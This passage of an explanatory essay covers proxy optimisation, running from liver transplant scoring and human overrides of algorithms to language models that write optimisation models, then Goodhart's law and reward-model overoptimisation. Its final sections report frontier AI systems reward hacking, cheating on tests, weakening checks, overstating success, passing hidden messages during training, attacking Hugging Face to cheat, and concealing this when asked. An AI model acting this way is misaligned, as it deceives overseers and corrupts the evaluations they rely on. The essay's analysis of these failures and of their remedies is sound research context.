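The same review describes how errors get into a system like this. In September 2019 an untested change went live alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days it altered how many patients appeared in the liver ranking. In 2023 the agency set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero, although it had been statistically significant when analysts updated the score's estimates the year before.

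Corrections can take a long time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records "unexpected results" when analysts tried to update the estimates, which led them to examine the choice of baseline year. The advisory group agreed on a more recent baseline in spring 2021, but updated estimates did not reach the scheme until October 2022. The charity PSC Support complains in *NLOS*, its response to the draft of an official review, that other agreed changes had waited more than five years. Under the old system, a surgeon who noticed such a fault could have allowed for it in her next decision.

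PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. According to its response, the September 2025 draft recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and that a new need-based score include quality of life. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a public score calculator. The charity asked that centres keep choosing the recipients of some livers until the new system had proved fair, because this discretion had been "a lifeline" for some of its members.

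In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the researchers who had reported that the score favoured older patients.

### Accuracy as a justification

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan made a general case against systems that base decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their futures. Developers usually defend these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and her colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential systems, including a risk score used in American courts. They found that the same seven objections applied to all eight.

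Several of the objections raised by Wang and her colleagues match problems with the hospital software and the Wisconsin dropout warnings. A good prediction doesn't show what an intervention would change, the quantity predicted may not be the one that matters, and people may change their behaviour in response. The researchers add that the data often come from a different population, that many social outcomes are hard to predict at all, and that adjusting an algorithm can't remove every difference in accuracy between groups. Their last objection is that people need a way to contest decisions about themselves, and providing one uses up some of the savings that justified automation. Wang and her colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

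The liver score avoids the first objection better than most, because it predicts what will happen both with and without the transplant. It is more vulnerable to the objections about the target and about contesting decisions. Five-year survival is only a proxy for a longer and better life, and PSC Support reports that patients feel anxious and frustrated because they can't understand or query their priority.

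Some decisions require a prediction, whether a person or an algorithm makes them. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues contrast deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast, with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain. An American judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant will do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and others used New York City records to simulate replacing judges' choices with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

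This is a good answer to the claim that prediction is too inaccurate to be useful, since the judges' own predictions were apparently worse. But it doesn't settle what judges should aim for, and they may have been considering things the simulation didn't measure. The demand for evidence also seems right when accuracy is all a developer can offer. It applies less strongly to the liver scheme, which at least has records of who lived and died.

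### When people override the model

A common compromise is to let staff override a model's answer. Field evidence suggests that this helps only when staff have relevant information that is missing from the model.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software recommended what to stock and merchants could override it. The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average. They lowered profit on mature and declining products, which had long sales records, but raised it on products whose sales were still growing, for which the software had little history to learn from. The retailer would therefore do better to allow overrides only for new products than to allow or forbid them all.

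People also differ in how well they override algorithms. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared American judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. By measuring the results of each person's overrides, an organisation can find out who should be allowed to make them. The number of overrides alone doesn't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

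Jiankun Sun and colleagues (2022) studied overrides in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Packers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items to waste as little space as possible. They departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a larger box. Sometimes they had better information, for example that an item could be folded. In other cases the prescribed arrangement was too difficult or too much trouble. Either way, switching boxes took extra time.

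The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to suggest a larger box for those packages from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The original model had no term for packing time or for the difficulty of an arrangement, and the overrides showed where those omissions mattered. UPS similarly used its drivers' habits to correct its route model. Neither company had to decide in each case whether the worker or the computer was right. But a model that predicts overrides also learns from mistaken ones, so Alibaba may now be using some boxes larger than necessary.

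### Language models that write optimisation models

In all these cases, specialists wrote the model. A language model can now do much of that work from a description in ordinary words. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, give a small example of the steps. A factory makes colour printers at a profit of $200 each and black-and-white ones at $70. One team can make at most 20 colour printers a day, another can make at most 30 black-and-white ones, and a machine that both teams need can fit paper trays to at most 35 printers. The language model turns this *description* into a *formulation*:

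maximise 200c + 70b subject to c + b ≤ 35, 0 ≤ c ≤ 20 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 30, with c and b whole numbers

It then writes the formulation as code for a *solver*, a program that finds the optimum. The *answer* is 20 colour and 15 black-and-white printers, for a profit of $5,050.

The solver matters because language models are less reliable when they do the optimising themselves. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 200 fully specified problems and no solver. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the constraints in 65% of cases and came within 0.1% of the optimum in 30.5%. When the models met the constraints, their solutions averaged 89% to 96% of the best possible value.

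Most formulation benchmarks run the code a language model writes and compare the resulting objective value with a reference. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way on 561 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.3% right, ahead of GPT-5.5 (79.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (78.8%), and the weakest model got 37.1%. Newer models would probably score higher. Accuracy also varied by type of task, from 93.9% on problems that split into independent parts to 27.3% on five tasks that called for an advanced technique that adds variables only as the solver needs them.

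A solver's report of an optimum applies only to the optimisation model it was given. Language models wrote 6,171 programs, and the solver reported an optimum for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those optima had the wrong value. Correct programs took 1.5 to 2 times as long to solve in total as experts' versions, though less time than conventional versions.

### What a matching answer leaves untested

Even the right value doesn't prove that the formulation is right. Suppose a language model leaves out one of the printer factory's limits:

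| Limit left out | Colour | Black-and-white | Modelled profit | Matches the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | $5,050 | Yes |
| Tray machine | 20 | 30 | $6,100 | No |
| Black-and-white team | 20 | 15 | $5,050 | Yes |

The last formulation passes because the black-and-white team has spare capacity in the optimal plan, so its limit doesn't affect the result. If the colour team is off one day, the faulty model calls for 35 black-and-white printers, but the black-and-white team can make only 30. *OptArgus* also found errors in outputs that reached the reference value.

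Running the language model's formulation and the reference formulation on many sets of data would expose this mistake, but not a fault in the problem description. Suppose the factory can sell only 12 colour printers a day and the description doesn't mention it. Both formulations omit the limit, so they agree on every set of data, and the factory makes eight colour printers a day that it can't sell. In a benchmark, the description is assumed to be complete, but in practice someone has to find out what it should include.

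### How practitioners write models

Lawless and his colleagues interviewed 15 people in the United States who had built optimisation models for real projects in fields such as logistics, health care and defence. The participants described six stages: working out what the problem was, preparing data, formulating the model, coding it, checking it and putting it to use. They often had to go back to earlier stages.

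Clients' first descriptions of their problems were vague and sometimes contradictory, and the knowledge needed to improve those descriptions was spread among managers, engineers and the people who would use the result. One consultant said that some clients who asked for optimisation only needed to change a business process. People also could not settle on a model until they knew what records existed, and some participants spent 70% of their time cleaning data.

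Missing constraints usually emerged when a client saw a solution. An analyst in transportation said that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model", and recalled telling the client, "you didn't tell me that." Another participant found that showing people a proposed plan was the best way to get them to look at it critically.

The 99% figure is one person's impression, and a sample of 15 people, six of them doctoral students, can't show how common these experiences are. But the accounts are consistent with the first UPS routes and the Boston school schedule, where serious faults appeared only when people saw or tried the result. They also suggest that writing the formulation, which is the part benchmarks measure, is only one of the difficulties.

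Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows*, argue that AI agents can take over from specialists, who are too few and each have blind spots. An agent can draw on knowledge of many industries, propose several formulations, test them and keep improving the best. Li, Jin and colleagues offer two case studies, one on scheduling work in data centres and one on tuning an algorithm, and admit that their approach has no built-in way to verify its results mathematically.

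In both cases a computer can measure performance, so repeated trials can improve the result. They don't help with the unsaleable printers unless the test includes sales. An agent could ask the factory about demand, and might think of more such questions than a busy consultant would, but it would still depend on the answers and on someone noticing if the plan was wrong. A consultant in the interviews worried that untrained people would get a wrong answer from such a tool "and not know it".

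### Asking a model questions

Other tools leave the formulation to experts and help users question it. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains an existing model in plain language and answers questions by changing the model and solving it again. Users can look up parts of the plan or ask why no plan is possible, how sensitive the result is to an input, what would happen if a number changed, or why the plan leaves something out.

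In one of the examples, a user asks why the plan doesn't include a steam boiler or a furnace. The system adds a constraint that requires at least one of them, solves the model again and reports that the cost would rise from $673,000 to $1,329,000. A manager who wants a boiler in case the usual heat supply fails can then consider whether that protection is worth the extra $656,000. Near-optimal plans allow the same comparison, but here she can ask for it in her own words.

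The answer still comes from the model. If the model leaves out breakdowns, the $656,000 includes nothing for the production that a boiler would save when the heat fails. *TACIT*, the system that repairs models from users' corrections, could add a rule requiring a boiler if she kept putting one back into the plan, but she would have to know that she needed one.

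## AI systems trained to maximise a stand-in for the goal

The language models that write and explain optimisation models are themselves products of optimisation. Developers run a program that searches for values of a language model's billions of adjustable numbers that score well on some measure. That measure stands in for what the developers want, so the resulting model can fall short in the same ways as an optimised diet or delivery route.

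### Reward as a model of what people want

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system produces an answer or takes a series of actions, a *reward function* turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many repetitions, the system has a *policy*, or way of choosing what to do, that gets a high average reward. Developers can write some reward functions by hand, such as one point for each test that a piece of code passes. Nobody knows how to write one for helpful advice, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices.

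In the notation used so far, the reward is g, what people want is f, and training searches for the policy with the highest g. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates two sources of error: the reward model may predict people's choices wrongly, and those choices may not match what people want. In an early experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand by video, and the hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

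### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people try to use it "for control purposes". His point is close to the Lucas critique. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

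*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished a year earlier:

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error, as in the optimizer's curse.
- *Extremal*: optimisation reaches options unlike any for which the measure and the goal went together. Longer answers may be better up to a page, but not up to fifty pages.
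- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together only because of a third factor. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: whoever is being measured manipulates the measure.

Regressional errors alone need not make optimisation harmful. If values and errors are normally distributed, the shrinkage formula implies that a higher score still means a higher expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are.

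In a hypothetical example of *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Answer quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores quality exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault and gets an enormous random score.

| Answers to choose from | Average quality of the choice, if faulty answers are ordinary | If faulty answers have a quality of −5 |
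|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when too much optimisation is useless, as in the middle column, and *strong* when it does harm, as in the last column. A moderate search works well in both columns.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. They used this model to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and checked the results against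 the gold reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is zero at the start, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The smaller model's score kept rising, so someone watching only that score would see steady improvement.

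For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best number of answers to choose from would be about 150, and choosing from about 24 million would erase the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how quickly the divergence grows, because each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline started later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, but the researchers tried only those two sizes.

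The experiment leaves out the second source of error because the gold reward is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also warned that their systems were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for systems that could. Within those limits, the curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

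### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about objectives that omit something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute far enough means lowering another. The objective rewards only some of the attributes, and the optimiser maximises it.

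Their example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and values the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort to measure, and well-being is very hard to measure. The owner rewards only revenue and engagement, so the system maximises those. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero.

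The loss is limited here because no attribute in the example can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, for any level of welfare, full optimisation leaves people below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem requires that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the world stays both feasible and good. This holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value than the last and takes at least as many resources. The theorem also assumes that the optimiser never stops, so it doesn't show that a little optimisation is harmful. In the example, the first part of the search helped.

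### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well without doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, which tests AI systems, described systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the systems about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed they knew users did not want them, so misunderstanding was not the cause.

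Telling a system not to cheat made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's figures:

| Instruction | Share of attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Keep to the methods the designer had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
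| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Later tests found widely varying rates. The first two rows below come from Rogero's review. The third comes from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the last two from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to hack an early version of METR's MirrorCode tasks | About 80% of attempts |
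| Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieved a known solution to a programming task instead of working one out | 63% of successes |
| GPT-5.4 | Cheated in cybersecurity tests | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Went beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0% |

The rates aren't comparable across tests, because each test has its own tasks and its own definition of cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran the cybersecurity tests and counted any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the task's scope as cheating. All five systems it tested tried to cheat, although it had not prompted them to.

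Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a system can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of human work. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them discarded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

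The most serious case involved OpenAI's systems. In July 2026, according to Rogero, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. For more than two months before that, systems in training had exploited an internal software tool to pass messages to each other. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and continued training, but within days the systems found another way to use the same tool. Hitch's warning about criteria that need repeated constraints also applies here.

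Evidence on whether more capable systems cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though each found an exception in one company's models, and a third that found the opposite. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

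A low rate is good news if the tests catch most of the cheating. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later systems showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Asking the systems can't settle this, because AISI found that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked", as quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI's 0% is strong evidence about the kind of situation it tested, which the company modelled on the Hugging Face attack, but weaker evidence about others.

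### Effects on other behaviour

Learning to hack rewards can change how a system behaves in other situations. In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, a language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. These behaviours increased at about the time its cheating began to succeed, but did not increase in a comparison run that penalised cheating. Further training on human preferences removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but, as Rogero notes, not from more complex tasks.

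The problem also occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined records of people working with coding agents and found many cases in which the agent overstated its success or weakened a check on its work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### Remedies and their tests

Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original policy. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have, though they thought the result might depend on their settings. Stopping early is useful if developers know where the true reward peaks, but finding that point requires some way to measure the true reward.

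Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction in which training moves a model instead of how far it moves. They found that the updates changed direction much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones, so they confined the updates to directions taken from a clean run. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the use of shortcuts but did not rule them out, and it preserved more of the model's real performance.

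Developers can also train an ensemble of several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. In the invented example, if three reward models had independent faults, only one answer in a billion would get an enormous score from all three. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a version of Gao's experiment and found that over-optimisation practically disappeared in best-of-n sampling and decreased in reinforcement learning. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because reward models trained in similar ways make similar errors. Robust optimisation had the same difficulty with the faulty scale that mislabelled every pallet.

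Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and use them to update the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. Four rounds give twice the benefit of two, but doubling it again takes sixteen. Updating doesn't help with regressional errors, which are part of α.

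Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion for omitted attributes. The owner of the recommendation system could let it raise revenue and engagement to 5, then change its objective or stop it. This works if the system changes things slowly compared with the owner's updates to its objective, doesn't waste resources and doesn't prevent the owner from stepping in. The system could instead leave diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 19.5, but it would need information about which attributes to leave alone, and those are the ones missing from its objective.

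**Quantilizers.** A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, doesn't take the best option. It starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the top fraction q by score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition. Apart from ties at the threshold, an option with an ordinary probability of P(x) gets a probability of

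P(x)/q if its score is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, however wrong the score is.

A quantilizer with q set to 1% chooses a faulty answer 10% of the time in the invented example. Its average quality is 2.43 if faulty answers are ordinary and 1.93 if they are bad, regardless of the number of answers. Both averages are higher than those in any row of the table. But if q is set to 0.1%, the quantilizer chooses only faulty answers. The right q depends on how common the faults are, which the designer may not know.

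The guarantee also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If ordinary behaviour would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1% solves it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimisation in general for a similar reason, that it would probably reduce performance too much. The paper treats shortening the planning horizon as more promising. For example, an agent that writes its own tests and then its code may learn to write easy tests if training rewards it for passing them. If training instead judges each step by its immediate results and an overseer's approval, the agent has no incentive to write easy tests to help its later code pass.

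Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. Developers can also monitor the reasoning that many systems write out before answering. But if they use the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the verdict becomes another target, and a system may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the system during training that reward hacking is allowed. In Anthropic's experiments, this largely stopped reward hacking from leading to other bad behaviour, presumably because the system was no longer learning to defy instructions. It doesn't stop the reward hacking itself, and later work found that it doesn't always prevent the other bad behaviour.

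### Where success can be checked exactly

This caution is unnecessary when the reward matches the goal exactly. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If the reward is 1 when the checker accepts a proof and 0 when it doesn't, a high score means a valid proof, barring a bug in the checker. The ε in the 2ε bound is then practically zero, and searching harder can only help. An unusual proof is as good as an ordinary one, so staying close to what people usually do has no benefit.

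Hard optimisation has worked very well in such fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

The checker guarantees only that the proof matches the stated theorem. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks for a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and its proof is valid. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. The statement of a famous conjecture is usually short, and many mathematicians can check it, but a full specification of a large program may be as hard to get right as the program itself.

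Ordinary software tests are weaker than proofs, because they cover only some inputs and an agent may be able to read or alter them. Most work has no exact check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

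That result is early, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as systems improve. It also doesn't show whether the papers failed because the agents lacked ability or because they pursued the wrong target. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. If a laboratory trained agents on reviewers' verdicts, the agents might improve faster at convincing reviewers than at doing research.
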